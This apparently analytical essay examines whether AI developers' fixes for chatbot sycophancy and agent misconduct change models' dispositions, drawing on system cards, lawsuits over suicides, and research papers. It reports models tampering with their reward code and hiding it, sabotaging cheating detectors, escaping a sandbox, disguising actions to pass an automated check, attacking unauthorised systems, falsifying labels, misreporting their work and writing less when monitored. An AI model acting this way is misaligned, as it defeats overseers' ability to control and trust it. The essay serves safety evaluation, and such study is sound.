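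### Changes around the model

Some of these improvements came from the system around the model. In October, OpenAI was also expanding access to crisis hotlines, adding reminders to take breaks, and sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65 per cent fall in poor replies about self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards. Because the figure combines the two, it is useful for deciding whether ChatGPT is safe enough to sell, but much less useful for learning whether the model's disposition changed.

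The May 2026 update combines the two as well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation and added "safety summaries", which are short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things a user has said in other chats. The system shows these notes to ChatGPT when they seem relevant to a serious risk. For example, a question that looks innocent in a new chat could look very different beside a note saying that the user talked about suicide the day before.

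OpenAI reports that safe replies improved by 50 per cent in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in those about harming others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent on suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent on harming others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If 50 per cent is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent.

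The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. They also did not directly help people like Allan Brooks, because OpenAI limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

The clearest example of a change outside the model comes from Anthropic. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the model responded when users discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of them by changing the system prompt on its own website, and said it was working to fix the training for future releases.

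If the tendency remains in the weights, a business that builds a service on the same model with its own system prompt may not benefit from that change. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably call this suppressing a symptom, and Anthropic's description is similar.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, which protected people from that model but did not show whether the company could have fixed it.

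### The models of 2026

Anthropic's regressions show that a repair doesn't automatically carry over to the next model. Ordinary software has regressions too, so this isn't strong evidence of a hidden drive. But a software engineer can usually keep corrected code and run the same check on every later version, while a developer who trains a new model can reuse the data and tests but has to produce the good behaviour again.

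The most recent results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply, so a long conversation can develop in different directions, and every reply counts toward the result, not only the last. Astra, the company's most capable released model, did better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors.

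OpenAI also gave Astra conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message revealed the user's intent. It ran these with and without the safety notes, and reports significant gains in every set. Astra improved even without the notes, so at least some of the gain came from the model. But OpenAI writes that its simulated users "have enabled continued improvements", which suggests that it uses them to guide development. This makes the simulated users better for tracking known problems than for finding new ones.

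Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. It also notes that Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

Companies' ratings of their competitors deserve more suspicion. Anthropic uses an automated tool called Petri to score sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions from 1 to 10, based on how often each behaviour occurs and how bad it is. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored about as well as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the experiment that 404 Media covered, Gemini and Grok also encouraged delusions more than Claude did, so Anthropic's ranking isn't merely self-serving.

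Even so, Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". A chatbot gets pushback when it tells an excited man that his discovery is wrong, and a model with a good average score can still respond by agreeing with him.

### Harm alleged since the repairs

A lawsuit filed in October 2026 concerns a death after the October 2025 update. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents, Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, say he had used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies for nearly three years without any sign of excessive use. They say he began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January 2026, starting with whether Stoicism was a cult.

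His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, although it had information that he was 15. They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. He died by suicide on 22 April.

These are allegations, and the news report doesn't name the model. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, so he was presumably using a newer model for the last two months. If the parents are right about the conversations, OpenAI's fixes didn't prevent a serious failure of the kind they were meant to address.

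One failure can't show that the fixes generally didn't work. The October model still gave unacceptable replies in 9 per cent of OpenAI's difficult conversations about self-harm, so some failures were likely even if the improvement was real. The family's complaint that nobody alerted them is also about the service around the model.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of whether newer models are safer, because people file suits long after the events. Many of the cases in Hindustan Times' round-up from late 2026 concern killings, suicides or alleged plots from 2025. Bowen Wan died in 2026, but she was using GPT-4o, so her case is evidence about leaving an old model available, not about whether the repair to GPT-5 lasted.

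### Training a narrow fault

Researchers can also deliberately give a model one fault and check what else changes. If sycophancy is a local defect, training a model to flatter should leave the rest of its behaviour much the same.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. In early tasks it could earn a reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by changing a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. Finally, they gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had never been trained to edit.

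The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and in 7 of those 45 it also tried to hide what it had done. A comparison model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

This experiment comes closest to testing the claim that flattery leads to something worse, and the effect was small. Sycophancy was only the first fault in the series. By the time the model reached the reward code, the researchers had also rewarded it for falsifying a checklist, which is much closer to tampering than political agreement is. The experiment shows that gaming can spread, but not that sycophancy alone would have led to tampering.

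Jan Betley and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), but they trained GPT-4o on code rather than sycophancy. In each of the 6,000 training examples, an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

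Their control experiment helps explain why. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the wider misconduct didn't appear. The code was just as insecure, so the model must have learned something about the sort of assistant that would write it without warning anyone.

Flattery could suggest a manipulative assistant or merely an eager and slightly foolish one, and it isn't obvious which. If it suggests a manipulative one, the fault might spread to many other behaviours.

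*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, tests sycophancy more directly. They looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Then they trained two small open models on data designed to produce each trait, or on data containing ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to maths problems. How far a model's activity moved along a trait's direction during training correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the model later showed.

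Training data aimed at one trait could also increase the others, and even training on flawed maths could increase undesirable traits. This is evidence against treating sycophancy as completely separate from a model's other habits. But the models tested are far smaller than ChatGPT, and the researchers deliberately used data that strongly displayed the fault. A company that gives slightly too much weight to thumbs-up ratings may not cause the same spread to other traits.

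The most useful experiment for judging repairs is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real programming environments where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

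The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since the training removed the misbehaviour where developers were looking but not elsewhere.

But the same paper reports that more varied safety training worked better. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment, which largely stopped the cheating from spreading to other misconduct. The result supports caution about narrow fixes more than it supports the idea that developers can only hide symptoms.

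OpenAI could run a more direct test with models it has already built. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users more than the version it replaced. OpenAI could give both versions the same programming tasks, including some that are impossible, and count how often each falsely reported success. If the update also made more false reports, that would suggest a link between flattery and false reporting, the two things ChatGPT did to Brooks. The versions differed in other ways too, so a cleaner experiment would change only the weight given to users' ratings in training.

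### Is success at patching worthless as evidence?

In a footnote on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a successful patch wouldn't mean that companies had addressed the "generator of weirdness". They are right that a patch could work without changing the underlying tendency, but some results would be much easier to explain if the tendency had changed.

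A good result on the problem that developers trained against is little help in judging whether the repair is deep or superficial, because either would produce that result. A test on a related problem that nobody trained against is more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deeply repaired model would pass 95 per cent of such tests and a superficially repaired one 60 per cent. One pass would be only weak evidence of a deep repair, but five passes on five unrelated forms of the problem would be about ten times as likely if the repair was deep (0.95/0.60 to the fifth power).

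GPT-5 is an example of how far a fix can reach. The reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, so OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning version to admit failure when a coding task was impossible, a tool was broken, or a request lacked something it needed. In tests of these situations, the rate of deceptive replies fell from 47 to 17 per cent for coding, from 61 to 11 per cent for broken browsing tools, and from 87 to 9 per cent for missing images.

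OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer. The share of cases in which the model correctly declined rose only from 44 to 53 per cent. The test measures something slightly different, and some of its questions may be harder. Still, the improvement was largest in tests that closely resembled the training, as you would expect if the fix was fairly narrow.

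Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests that OpenAI built after training finished. In one, the model ran into a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. Sol tried to get round it in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra in 19 per cent. In another, a second AI model had refused permission for an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

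A third test used very difficult hacking exercises in which OpenAI placed the answer both in the proper target and in a system the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but says it didn't build training exercises to target this test. Training against misconduct in some situations seems to have reduced it in a new one, which should count against Yudkowsky and Soares.

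An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was less reassuring. The institute simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, Astra often asked for permission first but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

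Astra also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake, the result is weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. But Astra still attacked targets outside the exercise in a test run by an external party, so it's hard to call the repair complete.

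OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 real coding tasks also partly supports both sides. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Less serious flags became rarer too, including those for deception, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. Suppressing some kinds of misbehaviour could have caused another to increase. The increase could also be due to chance or a side effect of greater ability, since nobody predicted it beforehand.

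All of these tests concern agents that exceed their permission, a different fault from agreeing with a deluded user. They can show whether training generalises, but a test of the original claim would need cases closer to it. Before seeing any results, outside researchers could write down new ways a chatbot might go along with someone too readily. For example, it might agree with a jealous husband who sees proof of an affair in his wife's shopping lists, or with an accountant who gradually talks himself into believing that missing money isn't missing.

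The researchers would then run long conversations of each kind with both the repaired model and the earlier version. If the repaired model still resisted delusions but encouraged the husband and the accountant as readily as before, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a strong case that the repair was superficial. If its failures fell by a similar amount in all of these conversations, including when it worked as an agent, the claim that developers had only hidden a symptom would become much less plausible.

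A model could also behave well because it recognises the test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI found that Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness. But a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily include everything that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found signs of awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

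A second kind of test relies less on unexpected prompts. Researchers could retrain the repaired model and a similar model that never had the fault on a small number of flattering replies, then see which starts encouraging delusions sooner. If the repaired model did so after twenty examples and the other only after a thousand, the old tendency was probably still there. Researchers could also use Chen and colleagues' method to check whether internal activity associated with sycophancy remains high while the model writes a suitably cautious reply.

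## What each view implies for testing long-running agents

A long-horizon agent works on a task for hours or days, taking many actions with little human input. A company might ask one in the evening to find out why its website is slow, and let it read files, run programs and try changes until morning. Software carries out each action the model writes, adds the result to the text in the model's context window, and prompts the model for the next action. After a few hours, most of that text is the model's own output and the computer's responses, and very little comes from a person.

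### Yielding and persisting

Long chats and agent runs both last much longer than most tests. Tests for delusion reinforcement usually last 12 to 20 turns, whereas Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks, and an agent could take thousands of actions in one night. In both cases, the model also builds on its own earlier output.

But chatbots and long-running agents tend to fail in different ways. ChatGPT failed Brooks by yielding to him when he wanted his theory to be true. An agent working overnight has nobody to yield to, and often fails by persisting when it should stop, for example by looking for a way round a restriction instead of reporting that it is stuck. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests* reports that in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. Some tasks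 were difficult or impossible to complete as set, and some agents that got stuck tried other routes.

Both kinds of failure might come from eagerness to give people what they asked for. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding work to being too eager to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively. Similarly, an employee afraid of disappointing the boss might praise a bad plan in a meeting, then break a rule to carry it out.

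False reports are the closest match between chatbot and agent failures. ChatGPT told Brooks that its attacks on encryption had worked, and an agent left running overnight can likewise claim to have finished a job it couldn't do. OpenAI tests for this with coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. These tests matter more for agents than for chatbots, because a user who was asleep while the agent worked has little besides its report to go on.

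### Why short tests mislead

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake at each step. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a serious mistake is 0.999ⁿ, so it would fail in about 2 per cent of 20-step runs and about 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs. A company that tested only 20-step runs would see about 98 per cent succeed and might think the agent was nearly ready.

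Real steps aren't independent, so the true figure for long runs could be much lower or higher. Here are three invented agents that all make mistakes at an average of 0.1 per cent of steps over 1,000 steps:

| When the agent makes mistakes | 20-step runs that fail | 1,000-step runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance at every step | 2% | 63% |
| 10% chance at every step in one task out of 100, and never in other tasks | 0.9% | 1% |
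| Never in the first 500 steps, then 0.2% chance at every step | 0% | 63% |

A company with the agent in the second row should test more kinds of tasks, since longer runs would reveal little. The agent in the third row would pass 20-step tests no matter how many the company ran.

Long runs can also go wrong suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some "meltdowns", from which it rarely recovered. The failures were concentrated in a few runs, which looks more like the second row than the first. The meltdowns didn't clearly correlate with the context window filling up, so running out of room for earlier text probably isn't the main cause.

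With a limited testing budget, a company has to trade the number of runs against their length. It would need about 3,000 steps without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.1 per cent per step. It could use 150 short runs, which would cover many situations but never test step 900, or three long runs, which would cover only three tasks.

Testers can save time by starting a test partway through a conversation. OpenAI did this in its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. It took past conversations between its staff and coding agents, removed the last turn, and had Astra write a new one. Astra received 34 serious flags, a rate of 0.063 per cent per turn. A low rate per turn can still mean a high chance of a flag over a long run. An agent that took 1,000 such turns would have a 47 per cent chance of receiving at least one serious flag if the turns were independent.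 That figure is only an illustration, because the flags came from an automated monitor and the turns may not be typical of long runs.

This method also can't show how Astra's own mistakes would build on each other, because the earlier part of each conversation came from a mix of models and the test stopped after Astra's first turn.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

"Goal drift" means an agent gradually moving away from the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by having models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Each model had a system prompt instructing it to maximise profits, but received news and stakeholder messages pushing it to reduce emissions instead. The simulation made it impossible to do both.

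The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to theirs for 30 steps with at most minor lapses. Taken alone, these results suggest that developers have mostly solved goal drift.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already been drifting for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure from the start, drifted too. Models that reason before acting generally did better, but only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the experiments.

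Gemini and Claude did much the same when reporters had them continue Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. The stock-trading simulation has no lonely or manic user, so it is good evidence that this weakness isn't confined to emotional chats. But it is evidence that models continue patterns, which they could do without any tendency to please the user.

Some models recognised the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In another experiment, the model had to minimise emissions first, then switch to maximising profits once it passed a certain threshold. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they already held, even though they had been instructed to use the whole budget. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as another case of models knowing what to do and not doing it, but this looks more like inertia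 than indifference.

A short test of obedience didn't predict which models would drift. Menon and colleagues gave the models a system prompt with one goal, immediately followed by a user message with the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it drifted in several of the longer experiments. The Gemini models usually followed the user instead, but drifted less than Qwen in some of those experiments. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that follows its instructions at the start will still follow them many steps later.

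The researchers ran each stock-trading experiment only ten times and a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, only five times. In the hospital simulation, the model had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to put the sickest first. A model that gave in was drifting by the researchers' definition, but many people would say it was doing the right thing. So the same model could get opposite scores under the narrow and wide senses of alignment.

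Menon and colleagues also warn that resistance to drift can be dangerous. An agent that never drifted could be harder to correct, and if it acquired a harmful goal, it would do more damage than an agent that drifts because it would pursue that goal steadily.

Drift is hard to catch because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions" (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). A check at the end may reveal it only after the agent has spent hours going the wrong way. The paper proposes training a second model to watch the agent as it works and correct any drift. This would help against unintended drift, but the second model would also need to recognise an agent that was deliberately working round its restrictions.

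### What OpenAI found in its own use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics, and staff were already using it on a limited basis when they saw it behave in ways that the company's tests before internal release had missed.

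Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction in their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked. This one often kept trying. In one case, staff asked it to take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and submitted its results publicly.

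In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. An automated check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised its actions to get past the check. OpenAI concluded that each step in a series can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests, and found that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.
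- It trained the model to take fewer actions without permission, partly by training it to remember its instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and reports that a model trained to remember them better stayed aligned for longer. In the dispute about chatbots, this supports the view that some apparent misalignment is a capability failure. The earlier experiments on chatbots suggested that forgetting wasn't the main reason their safeguards weakened. But an agent may have to remember a specific restriction for days, and it can't learn that restriction from general training in good behaviour. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that software that condenses earlier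 text to make room can silently erase parts of it. If a restriction is lost this way, the agent will carry on without it.

Forgetting can't explain everything OpenAI saw, though. When the model disguised its actions, it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the check. It therefore had the information it needed to know that the check was meant to stop it. The contest submission is more ambiguous, because the model might have lost track of the staff's instruction or given more weight to the contest's rules.

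OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it hadn't seen any serious circumvention since. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because OpenAI gives no numbers and replayed situations it had just designed the safeguards to handle.

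On the alignment view, the model's persistence in this episode is a disposition that the original tests failed to find. On the product-safety view, OpenAI acted as a careful manufacturer should when it limited early use, found a fault, withdrew the product and added protections. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different testing programmes.

### What the alignment view would test

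A tester who suspects a misaligned disposition wants to know how the agent will behave in situations nobody has tried. No test can cover them all, so the tester would choose varied situations and keep some out of training to see whether good behaviour carries over. For an agent that works overnight, the situations might include a task that can't be done honestly, a file that another agent has filled with bad advice, and a run that has already gone wrong.

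These tests should check whether an agent gives in too easily as well as whether it persists when it should stop. Training an agent to ask permission very often might stop it from overstepping but also make it abandon a sensible plan whenever anyone objects. Testers could give the same agent two tests, one with a user who keeps pushing for a bad idea and one with a barrier it has no permission to pass, and see whether improving on one makes it do worse on the other.

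Testers would also study the agent's reasons, because the same mistake made for different reasons can predict different behaviour elsewhere. In OpenAI's card, Apollo Research describes a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When told that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. It suggests that the falsification depended on what Astra thought the consequences would be, which a count of failures alone wouldn't have revealed.

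It is getting harder to learn a model's reasons by reading what it writes before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that telling Astra a monitor is reading its reasoning can make it write much less. The company is looking at alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

A model that suspects it is being tested can still behave worse than it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap can be partly explained by what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might treat a barrier in a hacking exercise as part of the puzzle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in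 real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they misestimated how often models respect warnings in real use.

This programme would miss harms that don't come from the model's tendencies. If a company gives an agent permission to delete customer records and someone asks it to delete the wrong ones, an obedient agent will delete them. The programme would also miss problems in how people oversee the agent. OpenAI's monitor lets users continue after a pause, and a user who has seen 20 false alarms may continue past the next one without reading it. To find out whether users do this, you would have to test the whole system with real people.

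Such a test also wouldn't measure how often failures happen in ordinary work. Testers choose situations in which the agent is likely to fail, so a 10 per cent failure rate in the test could mean one failure a day or one a year in ordinary work, depending on how often such situations come up.

### What the product view would measure

A product-safety engineer would start with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and what would prevent it. For the agent fixing the website, the list might include deleting the customer database, publishing a password and running up a large bill. The engineer could then deny the agent access to the database and passwords, and cap its spending. These measures apply whether the agent is misaligned, confused or following a careless instruction.

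The next step is to measure failures by exposure, as airlines count accidents per million flights, and the choice of unit matters. Suppose an agent oversteps once for every 50 obstacles it meets. If it meets one obstacle per 100 hours when filing documents and one per hour when fixing software, it will overstep once in 5,000 hours of filing but once in 50 hours of programming. A company that used the hourly rate from filing to predict failures in programming would underestimate them by a factor of 100.

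The product view would also require companies to report incidents and monitor agents after release. These measures work only if someone notices an incident and reports it quickly. Australia's prime minister said that on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into a government statistics service, then into three more government systems after running into obstacles. UA.News reports that the Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for not telling them until almost three months later. A company that had not noticed an incident like that in June could have honestly, but wrongly, reported none in July.

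Everett Lupton, a lawyer quoted in the same report, says nobody can follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions in a short time. He recommends limits on access, detailed activity logs and automatic shutdown when something unusual happens. OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which monitors its models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

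Recall is less effective for agents than for most products. A company can switch off a faulty model in minutes, but it can't always undo what the model did. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised contest entry, but other participants had already seen the idea behind it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The idea was harmless, but publishing someone's medical records would be just as hard to reverse.

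Incident counts are also a poor way to detect rare disasters. If a company sees no serious failures in 10,000 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million runs. Waiting for incidents is reasonable when each one is small and the company can learn from it, but makes much less sense when the first failure would be catastrophic.

The product programme would also miss a tendency that doesn't show up in the product being tested. An agent that books travel might never overstep because it rarely meets an obstacle, but the same model might overstep when another company uses it to manage servers. Product liability law would also have missed OpenAI's problems, because they arose before the model was on sale, and so would a regulator that looked only at released products.

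OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces allow a rough comparison between changing the model and changing the system around it. Agents had to handle email, sales and similar work despite ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy that told the agent when to stop and ask the user:

| Model | Harmful or unauthorised outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
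|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate without any change to the model's weights, which supports the product view. But Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so in these tests switching to the newer model helped more than adding the policy. OpenAI ran the tests itself and tested only one written policy. A spending cap or a locked database might have achieved more.

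### What training rewards

People who think training encouraged the wrong behavior would examine the rewards as well as the agent, because an agent that oversteps may be doing what it was rewarded for in training.

Suppose a developer's grading system gives an agent 10 points for finishing a task and 4 for honestly reporting that the task was impossible within its permissions. It deducts 20 points if it detects that the agent exceeded those permissions, but it detects only a quarter of these cases. An agent that finishes the task by overstepping will score 5 points on average (10 − 0.25 × 20), so training will favour overstepping over honesty. If the system detected half of these cases, the average would be 0, and training would favour the honest report.

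A developer could check for this by taking a task that an agent can't complete within its permissions, writing several endings, and seeing which one the grader scores highest. The endings should include a frank report of failure and a polished report that leaves out the obstacle. If the polished report scores highest, the developer has found a problem before training an agent on it. Shapira and colleagues similarly compared the rewards for agreeing with a user and for correcting them, but here the grader would have to assess a whole trajectory.

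OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra included changes to grading during reinforcement learning. But its penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions only train the agent to behave well if the grader catches most of the misconduct. Otherwise, the agent may learn to overstep in ways the grader doesn't detect.

Examining the rewards would miss tendencies that nobody rewarded, such as those left over from pretraining. It also requires access to the grading system, which outsiders rarely have.

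### Where OpenAI files these failures

OpenAI tests for both kinds of failure but reports the results in different sections. In October 2025, it listed its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance under "Disallowed Content", so a reply that encourages a delusion counted as forbidden output. By September 2026, the Astra card had simulated mental health conversations under "Health", beside tests of how well the model answers medical questions, and agents that evade restrictions or mislead users under "Alignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card published on 7 October, uses the same division.

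OpenAI's alignment training covers both chatbot and agent behavior. In the Alignment section of the Astra card, the company says it teaches the model good judgement with concrete challenges, including responding to signs of mental health problems and using common sense as an agent. OpenAI also lists violations of the Model Spec as a type of alignment failure. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so flattering a deluded user would seem to qualify.

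The two kinds of testing don't need separate tools either. Anthropic uses Petri to score how often models encourage delusions, and the UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to simulate the hacking exercises it tested Astra on.

Whether these harms are classed as alignment or product-safety failures affects what developers measure. The mental health tests measure the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. If 99 per cent comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 100 model replies has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one that does not comply. Measuring compliance across whole conversations would be more useful for comparing long chats with long agent runs.

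Release thresholds also differ. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Neither delusion reinforcement nor agent misconduct is among them, though the framework applies indirectly to agent misconduct. Because Astra was so capable at hacking, OpenAI had to add safeguards even for internal use, and it introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. A chatbot could become much worse for people with psychosis without approaching any of the three thresholds, though OpenAI could still decide not to release it.

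Testing for the two kinds of failure separately could also miss failures that involve both. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the Astra card about "dots", agents that are always on. If someone like Brooks had one, it might yield to him about whether his theory was true, then keep writing to government agencies about it all night. A test of delusion reinforcement might cover only the agent's replies to him, while a test of agent misconduct might pass the agent because he had authorised every email. To catch this failure, a tester would have to simulate both a user who becomes less and less reliable and an agent with the power to act for him.

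### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to a Wall Street Journal report that Rai cites, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

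OpenAI based this release decision on alignment tests. It didn't cite the model's skill at hacking or biology, and it didn't wait for anyone outside the company to be harmed. In April 2025, by contrast, it had launched its flattering update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

The decision also makes sense from the product view, because a tool that exceeds its owner's instructions and then misreports what it did is defective, and a manufacturer would have good reason to hold it back. The two views disagree about what should happen next. If this was an ordinary defect, OpenAI could fix GPT-6.1 Astra or release a better model, but if it reflected a wider tendency, OpenAI should expect related problems in that better model too.

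Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task, but also more likely to continue without asking permission. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewarded finishing more strongly than stopping could explain both changes, but OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

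OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, with their internet access cut off. Cutting off access is a product-style safeguard because it limits what a model can do, whatever its disposition.

OpenAI's card for the new models says they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating why. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

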